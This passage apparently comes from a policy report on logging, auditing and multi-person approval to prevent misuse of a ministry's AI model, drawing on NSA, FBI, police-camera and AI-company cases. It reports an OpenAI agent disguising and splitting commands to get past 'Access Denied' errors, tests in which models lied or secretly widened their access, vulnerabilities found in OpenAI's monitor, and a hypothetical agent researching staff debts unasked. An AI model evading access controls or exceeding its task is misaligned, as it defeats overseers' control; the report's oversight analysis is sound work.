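The chief of staff could ask an administrator to delete the entry. A *hash chain* doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people notice. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text of any length. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a chain, the program computes each hash from the new entry, *E*, together with the hash before it:

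*H*ₙ = *h*(*E*ₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁)

A toy version shows why this helps. Let each entry be a number, and let its hash be the last two digits of the entry plus seven times the previous hash, starting from 0. The log holds the entries 12, 45 and 30:

- 12 + 7 × 0 = 12, so the hash is 12
- 45 + 7 × 12 = 129, so the hash is 29
- 30 + 7 × 29 = 233, so the hash is 33

If the administrator deletes the 45, the last line becomes 30 + 7 × 12 = 114, and the chain ends in 14 instead of 33. Anyone could cheat a hash this simple by hand, but real hashes are typically 256 binary digits long.

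An administrator who controls the whole log can still recompute every hash and store 14 as if it had always been there. The ministry therefore has to send the latest hash to another body, such as parliament's audit office, every hour. Once the audit office has recorded 33, the altered chain no longer matches, which shows that someone tampered with the log. The administrator can still rewrite anything from the past hour without being detected. The audit office also can't restore a missing entry from the hash, so a second body needs an encrypted copy of the log itself.

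The audit office learns almost nothing about the questions from the hashes, provided the program adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the results. A variant arranges the hashes in a tree, which lets the ministry prove that one entry out of a million is genuine by showing that entry and about 20 hashes, without revealing the other entries. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates.

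OpenAI's safety framework lists an "uneditable database" of agents' actions as a possible safeguard, according to the Future of Life Institute. The list is illustrative, so it doesn't show that the company has built one.

A chain cannot reveal a query that was never logged. Anthropic's contractor platforms had this gap when a setting turned logging off, and the FBI has also run searches that it did not record. The ministry could detect unlogged queries by counting answers separately on the machines that run the model. If those machines produced 10,412 answers on a day when the log gained 10,409 entries, someone would need to account for the three missing entries.

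### Recording, reading and deterring

Logging only creates the record, while monitoring means a person or program reads it, either as the queries arrive or afterwards. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay mainly about models that might deceive their makers, counts logging as one part of monitoring, along with analysis and enforcement. It argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their strongest models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns.

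The share of queries that auditors need to read depends on the kind of misuse. If the ministry's auditors read a random 1 per cent of queries, they have a 1 per cent chance of seeing an official's single improper question. If he asks 100 of them, the chance that they see at least one rises to 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated misuse than a single act, but a blackmailer may need only one question about a legislator's debts. The auditors also have to recognise an improper question when they read it.

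Deterrence, by contrast, depends on what staff expect. An official who believes that somebody reads the log can be deterred even if nobody does, at least until he finds out. Even careful auditing may deter nobody if the people it catches face no consequences.

### What the NSA's audits caught

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, has audited its analysts' searches for many years. In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked how often its staff had deliberately misused their surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003. They came to light in different ways:

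| How the case surfaced | Cases |
|---|---|
| The employee's own admission, or a polygraph (lie-detector) test | 5 |
| An audit of the logs | 4 |
| A tip from a woman who suspected that an employee was listening to her calls | 1 |
| The letter gives no method | 2 |

At least seven of the 12 cases concerned a spouse or a current or former partner. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and had the system record the calls.

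When audits caught misuse, they caught it quickly. On his first day with access, a soldier searched for six e-mail addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and a review of the logs found the searches four days later. Reviews also caught a man who had looked up his wife, and another who had searched a country's telephone numbers to practise its language.

Other cases took years to come to light. In 2004 a civilian employee searched for his own home number and his foreign girlfriend's "out of curiosity". The system blocked the search on his home number, because it belonged to an American, but gave him records of his girlfriend's calls. The agency learned of this in 2011, when he mentioned it before a routine polygraph. Apparently nobody had followed up the blocked search, although refusals are among the easiest warning signs to find in a log. Another employee collected calls from nine women's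 numbers over about five years, until one of the women told a government colleague about her suspicions.

Audits accounted for only a third of the known cases, at an agency that takes surveillance records seriously. Their success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many cases remain hidden. The letter doesn't explain why audits missed the other known cases. The logs may have held evidence that nobody read, or the older systems may have recorded too little. Three of the five admissions came in connection with a polygraph, a test that few interior ministries give their staff.

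The penalties were probably a weak deterrent. Seven of the nine civilians retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them. The other two received reprimands, and one also received a ten-day suspension. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the man who had looked up his girlfriend, and the letter mentions no prosecution of anyone else. The three soldiers fared worse. Two lost rank and pay, and the third lost his access.

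None of the 12 cases was political. An auditor can often spot a search about an employee's partner by comparing the search term with the employee's contacts, but that check would not flag a question about a rival legislator.

### What outsiders found in police searches

Flock Safety sells American police forces cameras that photograph every passing car. Officers can search its database for a number plate across thousands of local networks, but must enter a reason for each search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025.

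More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches related to protests. Often the only reason given was "protest". Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 networks for one Tennessee plate and gave the reason as "protest veh." Some searches had a better basis. An Arizona officer entered "no kings rock threat" while investigating a threat against people attending a "No Kings" march, and EFF accepts that other searches may have concerned real crimes that the officers didn't name.

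In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, and that many of those searches involved no suspected crime. EFF's review of the year's findings also cited its evidence that police had used the network to track women seeking reproductive healthcare. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office gave "had an abortion, search for female" as its reason for a search. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her health, but documents that came out later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus. In 2026, after studying millions of searches, EFF concluded that police use of the network had moved well beyond specific investigations, and blamed the lack of a warrant requirement.

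Some of the names in the logs were misleading too. The Border Patrol had its own access during a trial in early 2025, which Flock says it has since paused. But local police also ran searches on behalf of federal immigration officers, and some lent those officers their logins. In those cases the log named a local officer, and only someone who already knew of the arrangement could find the federal agent behind the search.

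Outsiders could find the protest searches because officers had described them frankly. About a fifth of the searches that EFF reviewed gave a reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". In a set of 12 million, that is roughly 2.4 million searches that nobody can judge from the log. Any of them could have been for a stolen car or for an officer's former wife. Officers also learn from the published findings which words to avoid, so later logs may look better even if police do nothing differently.

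Flock has said it will make officers choose a specific crime from a menu. This should reduce empty answers, but an officer can still lie, and a menu removes the blunt wording that exposed the protest searches. The ministry would do better to require a sentence in the asker's own words alongside the case number.

### What AI companies record about their own staff

AI companies have published much less about their own logs. The Future of Life Institute's surveys ask which safeguards a company requires when many of its teams use a model internally. The two companies that told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they restrict guardrail-free models were xAI, Elon Musk's company, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The summer 2026 edition updates the answers:

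| Company | 2025 survey | Summer 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Keeps all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days; restricts guardrail-free models | Same logging, plus analysis of all internal use and live monitoring; restriction no longer among its answers |
| xAI | Filters against misuse; restricts guardrail-free models | Did not take part |
| Anthropic | Safeguards depend on the product, the type of harm and the use | Same answer |
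| OpenAI | Referred to its plans for models with "Critical" capabilities | Described its monitoring of internal coding agents |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No answer shown |

Z.ai is thus the only company in either edition that told the institute it logs everything, though the others may log just as much. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic called its approach "nuanced" and "rigorous", which could describe complete or patchy logs. Z.ai's missing answer about restricted access may mean that it dropped the rule, or just that someone missed a box on the form.

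Anthropic makes a more specific promise in its safety policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. Once its models can automate research in important fields, the company would move to an "eyes on everything" state, keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. The policy also includes enforcing usage rules against employees "up to and including the CEO", but only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

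OpenAI has given the most figures on monitoring. According to miclchen's literature review, *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. The monitoring model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and passes only suspicious ones to human reviewers. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. No real conversation set off the highest alert.

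The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had reported independently. This is good evidence that it catches obvious problems, but OpenAI said it could not confidently estimate how much the monitor misses. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that a pilot exercise by METR, an AI safety research group, found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system in October 2026. OpenAI wrote the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run of its most capable models.

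Near-complete coverage of coding is little evidence that the monitor covers the requests that matter most here, such as an executive asking for advice on outmanoeuvring a regulator. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups, which someone who wanted privacy would use. The monitor looks for agents that act against their user's intentions or break company policy. If an agent digs up a rival's secrets because its user asked it to, only the policy check could catch it, and only if the policy forbids such a request.

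### When an agent does the asking

So far each entry has had one asker. Now suppose the analyst in network security tells an AI agent to find out whether the voter register is safe, then goes home. Overnight the agent sends 4,000 queries to the ministry's model. Although she never asked it to, the agent uses some of them to look up the debts of staff who can edit the register, because people in debt are easier to bribe.

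When an analyst uses an agent to query the model, each log entry should name both and link to the instruction that started the work. Otherwise there may be no person accountable for the queries, or the analyst may appear to have investigated her colleagues' finances herself when the agent did it. If an agent starts other agents, each of them needs a link to the one that started it, so that an auditor can trace any query back to a person. The agent should also have no more access than the analyst, or officials will use agents to reach files they can't open themselves.

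A log has to keep the developer's standing instructions as well as the commands and the name of the person who gave them, because the instructions can be partly to blame for what a model does. In one case that miclchen describes, an OpenAI agent met "Access Denied" errors and tried to get round them by disguising commands and splitting them across several steps. The developer's standing instructions had encouraged this, and changing them made the behaviour rarer but did not end it. An investigator who saw only the commands would have blamed the agent or its user.

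Someone may also give a vague instruction on purpose. The chief of staff could ask his agent to "get me ready for tomorrow's committee hearing", expecting it to look into the committee members' taxes, and later deny that he had wanted that. The simplest remedy is to hold whoever starts an agent responsible for its queries, much as a manager is responsible for a team's work. That would be unfair to the analyst if her agent ignored a clear limit, but she could use the log to show that she had set one.

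Existing rules may not cover AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, by Apollo Research's Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), points out that most American government rules on insider threats define an insider as a person. Yet the military's AI platform has had more than 1.3 million users, and agents that military staff create there may work with sensitive unclassified data. The paper calls for agencies to monitor such models continuously, as they already monitor user activity on classified networks. Its argument rests partly on tests in which models lied or secretly widened their own access, though it stresses that models that do this in a test won't necessarily do it at work.

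At a minute each, the auditor would need 67 hours to read one night's 4,000 queries. She could instead read the analyst's instruction, a list of the files the agent opened and a sample of the queries, and go through the rest only if something didn't fit. She would then be reviewing the queries as one task, and the debt searches would stand out because they used files that the task didn't obviously need.

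### Who reads the log

The main objection to logging is that it shifts power to whoever can read the log. The ministry's log would show which legislators the anti-corruption unit suspects and which flaws in the voter register remain open. Because the log keeps the model's answers, it would also hold copies of the most sensitive facts from every file the model reads, and anyone who stole it could read them without access to the model.

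A log would also expose the people who ask. An official who thinks the minister has broken the law might want to ask the model how to report him, but that would be risky if the minister's office can search the log for "whistleblower". Anthropic's plan to look for worrying behaviour by insiders has the same problem, because an employee gathering evidence for a regulator may look much like one stealing secrets.

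AI companies already accept part of this argument when outsiders test their models. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it doesn't log outside testers' inputs and outputs before a model's release, to protect the testers' intellectual property. OpenAI offers testers the same on request where technically possible.

A log's owner also can't fully control who will read it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The requirement to keep new conversations ended in September.

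In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. The publishers had a legitimate need for evidence, and the court limited who could see it. But the users had no part in the dispute, and many had pressed "delete". Removing identifying details would protect people even less in the ministry's log, because the questions there are often about a named person.

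Deleting entries early is the simplest protection, but it can destroy evidence of misuse. Under a 30-day limit, the record of the NSA employee's 2004 search would have been gone almost seven years before he admitted to the search. The ministry could keep the text of ordinary queries for a short time, and keep the record of who asked, when, and which files were opened for much longer.

It could also seal the text. The system would encrypt each question and answer as it wrote them to the log, and nobody in the ministry could read them without a key. To prevent one person from opening the log alone, the ministry could split the key among several custodians, such as its inspector, a judge and a parliamentary committee. Adi Shamir published a neat way of doing this in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. The ministry picks a secret step, say 5, and gives the custodians 47, 52 and 57, which lie one, two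 and three steps above the key. Any two custodians can work out the step and count back to 42. A custodian who knows only that one step above the key is 47 can't tell what the key is, because the step could be anything. (Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around, so that a single share rules out no key at all.)

Sealing conflicts with monitoring, because auditors can't notice misuse in text they can't read. If they may open the log only when they already suspect someone, they would miss people nobody suspected, such as the soldier who searched for his former girlfriend. A program could read each query before the system seals it and show humans only the suspicious ones, much as OpenAI's monitor does. But whoever writes the program's instructions then has the power the seal was meant to remove. A minister could, for example, have it flag every question about whistleblowing. The log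 should therefore also include the program's instructions and every search anyone makes of the log.

The ministry could also publish summaries, such as the number of sensitive queries from each office every month. These expose few askers if small numbers are rounded, but they leave out important details. A monthly count of Flock searches would not have shown the public that any concerned protests or abortion, because the evidence was in the officers' own words. The office that compiles a summary could also misreport the numbers. The audit office could check them by choosing entries at random from the sealed log, having the custodians open them, and confirming that the ministry had counted each one under the right heading.

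## Requiring more than one person to approve a question

Requiring a second person to approve a question can stop the chief of staff before he reads the names of indebted legislators, which an audit of the log can't do. How much protection this gives depends on who the second person is and whether the system really can't answer without her approval.

### Who gives the consent

Institutions use four main arrangements:

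| Approver | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The asker's supervisor | Knows whether the task needs the answer | Often wants the answer too, and may have ordered the question |
| A colleague of equal rank | Quick, and good at catching slips | May expect the same favour in return |
| Another department, such as the legal office | Has no stake in the task | Knows less about it, and works for the same minister |
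| A judge or other outsider | Doesn't depend on the ministry for pay or promotion | Slower, and sees only the facts the ministry presents |

A supervisor's approval is probably enough for the request to list flaws in the voter register. The supervisor knows whether the analyst is responsible for repairing them, and the ministry gains nothing from refusing. Supervisor approval is a poor check on the question about legislators, because the chief of staff, who is asking it, reports to the minister. Approval by a colleague in the minister's office would be little better. The legal office could at least demand a case number and check it, but the minister can transfer its lawyers, which he can't do to a judge.

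An institution can combine these arrangements. A supervisor might confirm that the asker needs the answer for their work, and a judge might confirm that the law allows it. When peers approve each other's questions, the system can pick the approver at random, which makes it harder for two friends to trade approvals.

### Locking the files until enough people agree

Many systems record approval in a database, and an administrator who can edit the database can enter the approval himself. The ministry could prevent this by encrypting its police files, or the weights of a guardrail-free model, and splitting the key among several people, as it might for a sealed log.

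*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each person a single number. For any chosen threshold *t*, any *t* of the *n* key-holders can recover the key, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

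For the sealed log, where two custodians were enough, the shares lay on a straight line. When the ministry wants three people to agree, it uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Suppose the key is 20. The computer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

*q*(*x*) = 20 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

Five key-holders receive the curve's values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 25, 34, 47, 64 and 85. The key is the value at 0. The first three holders can recover it by computing 3 × 25 − 3 × 34 + 47 = 20, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. The first two can work out only that the key is the third holder's share minus 27, which doesn't narrow down the key because that share could be anything.

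If any three of the five shares are enough to open the files, the ministry can lose two and still open them, and a thief who steals two gets nothing. Requiring all five would be safer against misuse, but then one absent or stubborn holder could stop all work. Shamir warned that such a veto can paralyse a group.

A key to the police files opens them for every question, though, including ones the holders never saw. Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally suggests a better design. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key. The signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The ministry's machine could sign the exact words of one question and the list of files the model may use to answer it in the same way, and the computers running the model would answer only signed questions. The people who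 maintain the software on those computers could remove that check, so the ministry would also need to require several people's approval for software changes.

The scheme can also give some people more weight than others. In Shamir's example, the president holds three shares, which is enough to sign alone. A minister might find the same arrangement convenient, but it would exempt him from the rule that more than one person must approve a question.

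### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose that each approver wrongly consents to 5 per cent of improper requests. If two approvers judge independently, both make the mistake on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of them, or 0.25 per cent. Now suppose that on 3 per cent of improper requests both simply defer to a superior who wants the answer. The share that gets through is then

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.032

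or about 3.2 per cent, 13 times as much. More approvers hardly help if they defer on the same requests:

| Approvers | Improper requests that get through |
|---|---|
| One, who never defers | 5 per cent |
| Two, independent | 0.25 per cent |
| Two, who both defer on 3 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| Three, who all defer on 3 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| Two, who both defer on 1 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

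The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever deference is more common than two approvers making honest mistakes on the same request. Even ten approvers couldn't get the failure rate below 3 per cent. An institution gains more by making two approvers independent than by adding a third. The average also hides that the requests on which everyone defers come from the most powerful askers, including leaders who can overrule or replace their approvers.

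Extra approvers also block more proper requests. If each one wrongly refuses 5 per cent of proper requests, two together block almost 10 per cent and three block 14 per cent.

Approvers can make the same mistake even if none of them defers to anybody. This is likely when two people read the same misleading summary, or when the approvers are two copies of one AI model. A ministry that used two copies of a model to approve questions should count them as one approver.

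Collusion is a deliberate failure of independence. In Shamir's company, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a cheque. Suppose the chief of staff holds one of five shares, any three of which open the files. If each of the other four holders has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing to help him improperly, he has about a 5 per cent chance of finding two accomplices. If the ministry gives out nine shares, so that three holders are always available, his chance rises to 19 per cent, because he has eight people to choose from. If it keeps five but forbids him to use his own share, he needs three of the other four, and his chance falls to 0.4 per cent. In practice, anyone he approached could also report him.

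### Phone numbers the approvers never saw

The NSA used this kind of approval system for its phone-records programme. Under court orders that began in 2006, it collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said. According to Medine's *Statement of David Medine* (2014), an analyst could search for a number only after one of 22 designated officials had found "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government body that had examined the programme.

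One approval let the analyst see every contact of the approved number, every contact of those contacts, and every contact of those in turn. If each number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, these three steps, or "hops", would reach 65,640 numbers.

In January 2009, the government told the court supervising the programme that part of it had been running without these approvals. According to the order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) issued in March, the NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff, and software compared the list with new call records every day. In mid-January the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or 11 per cent, had the required approval. Staff were supposed to analyse a match further only if its number was approved, but the daily comparison itself broke the court's rules.

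The NSA explained that some of its staff thought the rules covered only "archived" records, not those just coming in. The judge wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The agency's own lawyers had approved the procedure, so a check by another department had failed. The agency had also assured the court in reports since August 2006 that the foreign numbers on the list met the standard. A lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and nobody corrected it. The NSA later said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

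Human analysts also bypassed the approvers. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, without knowing they were searching that database. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that an analyst had to switch on access deliberately. Even so, two analysts used another 280 unapproved numbers between December and January.

The designated officials never made a valid decision about these numbers, so none of this shows that they judged badly. Medine's board found no significant intentional misuse and blamed the programme's size and technical complexity. Enforcement failed because the software could search for a number whether or not anyone had approved it. The NSA did not add a technical block meant to stop that until February 2009. A ministry could repeat the mistake by requiring approval for questions that staff type but not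 for a program that scans the same files every night.

### Moving the decision to a court

The judge no longer trusted the agency to apply the rule, so for six months the government had to ask the court's permission for each search. The NSA regained the power to approve searches itself in September 2009. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. President Obama then ordered the agency to obtain a judge's approval for each number except in a true emergency, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later recounted.

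In February 2014, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed to take over applying the standard of suspicion, which it left unchanged. *Order Granting the Government's Motion to Amend the Court's Primary Order* (2014) takes its main reason from a 1948 Supreme Court decision on search warrants. Under that decision, a "neutral and detached magistrate" should draw conclusions from the evidence instead of an officer competing to solve crimes, even though the officer's conclusions may be reasonable. A judge with no interest in the result could be expected to reduce mistaken searches.

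The order also cut the search from three hops to two. If each number has 40 contacts, one approval then reaches 1,640 numbers instead of 65,640. Limiting what an approval allows may therefore protect more people than changing who gives it.

Judges approved 161 search terms in 2014, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding use of National Security Authorities* (2015). In 2013, when NSA officials still decided, the figure was 423. The officials may have been approving too many. emptywheel (2015), a blog on surveillance law, raised a similar possibility but cautioned that it would take more data to tell, and noted that 2013 had included a major terrorist attack. Analysts may also have stopped asking for useful searches because asking had become more trouble. A related count, of Americans whose records the agency searched in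 bulk data or sought through individual applications, fell much less, from 248 to 227.

The court accepted the work on the understanding that the number of search terms would stay close to its existing level of a few hundred a year. No court could approve every question that a ministry's staff put to a model. Approving searches one by one also didn't address the larger issue of whether the law authorised the programme itself, and Medine's board concluded that it didn't.

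### When nearly every request succeeds

The surveillance court approves more than 99 per cent of applications, a figure that critics often cite but that counts only final applications. In a letter to the Senate, the court's presiding judge argued that the figure is misleading because of the review that comes first (Walton, 2013, *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*). He explained that the government normally submits a draft a week ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff questions the government about the draft and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge then indicates whether he is inclined to approve it, and the government can add facts, narrow its request or drop it.

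Over three months in 2013, questions or decisions by the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters. This is fair evidence that the judges read what they signed. But the court compiled the figure itself, and Reggie Walton, its presiding judge, acknowledged that deciding what counts as such a change "can be a judgment call". High approval rates are also found outside secret courts. Between 2008 and 2012, judges refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps.

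A high approval rate can mean that approvers never look at the requests or that staff have learned to send only good ones. This also applies to the FBI's approval figures for its searches of foreign-intelligence data. A ministry could find out which is happening by mixing invented improper requests in with the real ones. If its approvers let through one test in 20, it would have evidence for the 5 per cent assumed above. Sending tests in a junior analyst's name and then in the minister's would also show how often approvers defer to rank.

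### Europe's rule for searches about a person

Britain's intelligence agencies relied instead on written reasons and later inspection. They intercepted communications in bulk and searched them using terms such as a person's e-mail address, known as *strong selectors*. An analyst adding a term picked a reason from a menu and explained in his own words why the search was necessary and proportionate. An independent commissioner inspected these explanations and in 2016 was "impressed by the quality of the statements".

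The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) held that when a search term is linked to an identifiable person, someone other than the analyst must check the justification before the search. Britain required a minister's personal authorisation for terms aimed at people known to be in the country, but had no general system of prior approval for searches about individuals. Partly for this reason, the judges unanimously found that the bulk interception system violated the right to privacy, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

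The ruling doesn't demand a judge for every search. Britain and the Netherlands had argued that having to justify search terms in the original authorisation would seriously weaken bulk interception, and the court accepted that listing all of them might not be feasible. It divided the work by level:

- A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, authorises the operation as a whole.
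- That authorisation names at least the categories of search terms.
- For a term tied to a person, a separate official inside the agency checks the written justification first.

For the ministry, this is more practical than sending every question to a judge. An outside body could approve a category such as "flaws in election software" once a year, and a second official could check each question about a named person. However, the ruling sets only a minimum, and an internal approver would meet it even for the question about legislators, where internal approval is weakest.

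Questions put to a model do not always contain a name. "Which legislators have hidden debts?" contains no strong selector, but the answer identifies people. The ministry would have to apply the rule to any question likely to produce names.

### Delay and emergencies

Suppose the ministry's staff send 2,000 questions a day and the rules mark 2 per cent as sensitive. If two people each spend ten minutes on every one of those 40 questions, approval takes more than 13 hours of staff time a day. Marking 10 per cent would take 67 hours, and the approvers would soon start signing without reading. Narrow rules about what counts as sensitive therefore help ensure that approvers read what they sign. For an agent that sends thousands of queries overnight, people can realistically approve only the task, the files and an end date.

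Some questions can't wait even for a prompt approver. If someone attacks the voter register the night before an election, the analyst needs her list of flaws at once. The surveillance court wrote two emergency exceptions for phone records:

| | 2009 order | 2014 order |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Imminent threat to human life | An emergency that leaves no time to get the court's order |
| Who decides | The government | The NSA's director or acting director |
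| Report to the court | By 5 p.m. on the next business day | As soon as practicable, within seven days |
| If the court disagrees | Not specified | Measures such as destroying the results and recalling reports |

Both exceptions kept the standard of suspicion but moved the judge's check to after the search, when the government still had to show the facts that justified it. The 2014 version is looser about grounds and timing but clearer about consequences. An exception without consequences would soon become the normal route, so an outside reviewer should also see how often each office uses it.

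The ministry can destroy files and reports, but an official who has read three names will remember them. It could reasonably allow an emergency route for repairing the register and close it for questions about legislators or the loyalty of police officers, where reading the answer may be all the asker needs. The question about postponing the election is harder. Officials have the best reason to ask it in a real emergency, but an official who wants emergency powers for bad reasons will also call it urgent. For that question, the ministry could keep a judge or someone from parliament's audit office on call rather than waive approval.

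### Approval for AI models

Forethought's proposals against AI-enabled coups include restricting the use of models without guardrails. A company could make staff use them through a channel that logs and monitors everything, or it could require permission from several people. A model that could help someone seize power seems to need both restrictions, since logging a question doesn't prevent the model from answering it.

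Forethought wants the restriction to hold even against the most senior insiders, and suggests that a test team try to get unauthorised access under realistic conditions. Such a test would be a good way to find gaps like the NSA's, where the software didn't enforce a sound rule.

Requiring approval for questions to one model does little if staff can fine-tune another until it no longer refuses. A company would have to control fine-tuning too, for instance by dividing development between teams so that nobody can carry out every stage alone. Forethought concedes that such measures can slow work down, and argues that the less burdensome they are, the more likely a company is to keep them when it is under pressure. Some companies might avoid the problem by never training a guardrail-free model, but they would have to give up the safety tests that use one.

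A six-month pilot with 300 users at Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, shows how approval works in ordinary use (Huijts and Suilen, 2025, *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*). Students and staff used models from many companies through one gateway. Anyone who wanted to connect their own software directly to a model had to apply by describing the project, showing that they had first tried AI models on their own computers, and estimating their usage. Students also needed a teacher's or supervisor's endorsement.

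The technical team usually approved adequate requests within one or two business days, and turned some down. Applications ranged from well-planned theses to "please unlock GPT-5" with no plan. Huijts and Suilen found that requiring approval made people explain why they needed a powerful model and discouraged them from simply asking for the most expensive one. But the team decided informally and kept its records in e-mails, which led to "inconsistent thresholds and little audit trail". For a permanent service, they recommend standard forms, written criteria, fixed response times and reasons for each refusal, with a designated officer or committee in charge.

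The two men were assessing a system they had built themselves, and they do not report how many requests were made or refused. The stakes were low, mainly money and privacy, and nobody was trying to deceive the approvers. If consistency was hard even there, a ministry whose approvers face pressure from a minister can hardly rely on informal judgement.

Fontys approved access to a model, not individual questions. Its gateway counted each user's requests and tracked their costs but did not record what users asked. A student approved to use a model for a thesis could have used it for something else, and the team that had read the application could not have detected this from the gateway's records.

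## The FBI's searches of Section 702 data as a test of these rules

The FBI has applied nearly all of these controls to one collection of foreign intelligence. Between 2019 and 2024 it introduced written reasons, prior approval, penalties and a full audit for searches about Americans, and government lawyers counted violations before and after. The count fell sharply, but neither the controls nor the count covered one search tool.

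### How Americans end up in the data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, e-mails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves a *certification*, with rules for choosing targets and for searching what the agencies collect, and the agencies don't need a separate court order for each foreigner. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary of official documents.

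The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect both sides of a target's conversations. If an engineer in Boston writes to a supplier in Istanbul who is a target, her e-mails enter the database even if nobody suspects her of anything. An FBI agent who later searches the database for her name is making a *US-person query*, a search using a term tied to an American citizen, resident or organisation. The agent doesn't need a warrant for this search, but would need a court's permission to collect her e-mails directly.

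The fullest account of these searches is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog. It explains that every search must meet a *query standard* with three parts:

1. The agent's purpose must be to find foreign intelligence, such as information about a threat from a foreign power.
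2. He must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find it.
3. He must tailor the search so that it doesn't bring up other material unnecessarily.

If the FBI learns that a foreign spy has been asking the engineer about her employer's designs, a search for her e-mail address would probably pass. A search for her surname alone would fail the third part if many people share it. A search for embarrassing material in a possible informant's messages would fail the second part, unless the agent had facts linking him to a foreign power. A search for the engineer's address with one letter wrong would also fail the second part, because the agent has no facts about whoever uses that address.

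### What went wrong before the reforms

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit these searches. The division is independent of the FBI, although both belong to the department. From about 2016, the lawyers found more and more searches that broke the rules. Many staff had misunderstood the standard, and some ran people's names through the data just to check for anything suspicious. A batch tool made this worse by letting an agent run thousands of terms at once under one justification.

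In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's searches, as it actually carried them out, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches. The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021, according to the inspector general, the auditors found improper searches for:

- people arrested during the protests of summer 2020
- people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021
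- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- members of Congress

In each case the staff lacked specific facts suggesting that the search would find what the rules allowed them to look for. That doesn't prove a political motive, but an agent who had one could have run the same donor search, and nothing in the system would have stopped it.

Other violations were accidents. The FBI's systems searched many databases together and included Section 702 data unless the user chose to leave it out, so some staff searched it without knowing, much as NSA analysts had done with phone records. Staff also had to label each search as being about an American or not, which determined whether the extra protections applied. In 2021 the auditors found more than 60,000 wrong labels, and in over 90 per cent of them staff had treated an American as a foreigner.

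### The controls in the order they came

The FBI introduced some controls by choice, and others because the court or the Justice Department pressed it to:

| Date | New control |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff give a written reason before reading the results of a US-person query |
| June 2021 | A lawyer approves any batch of 100 or more searches |
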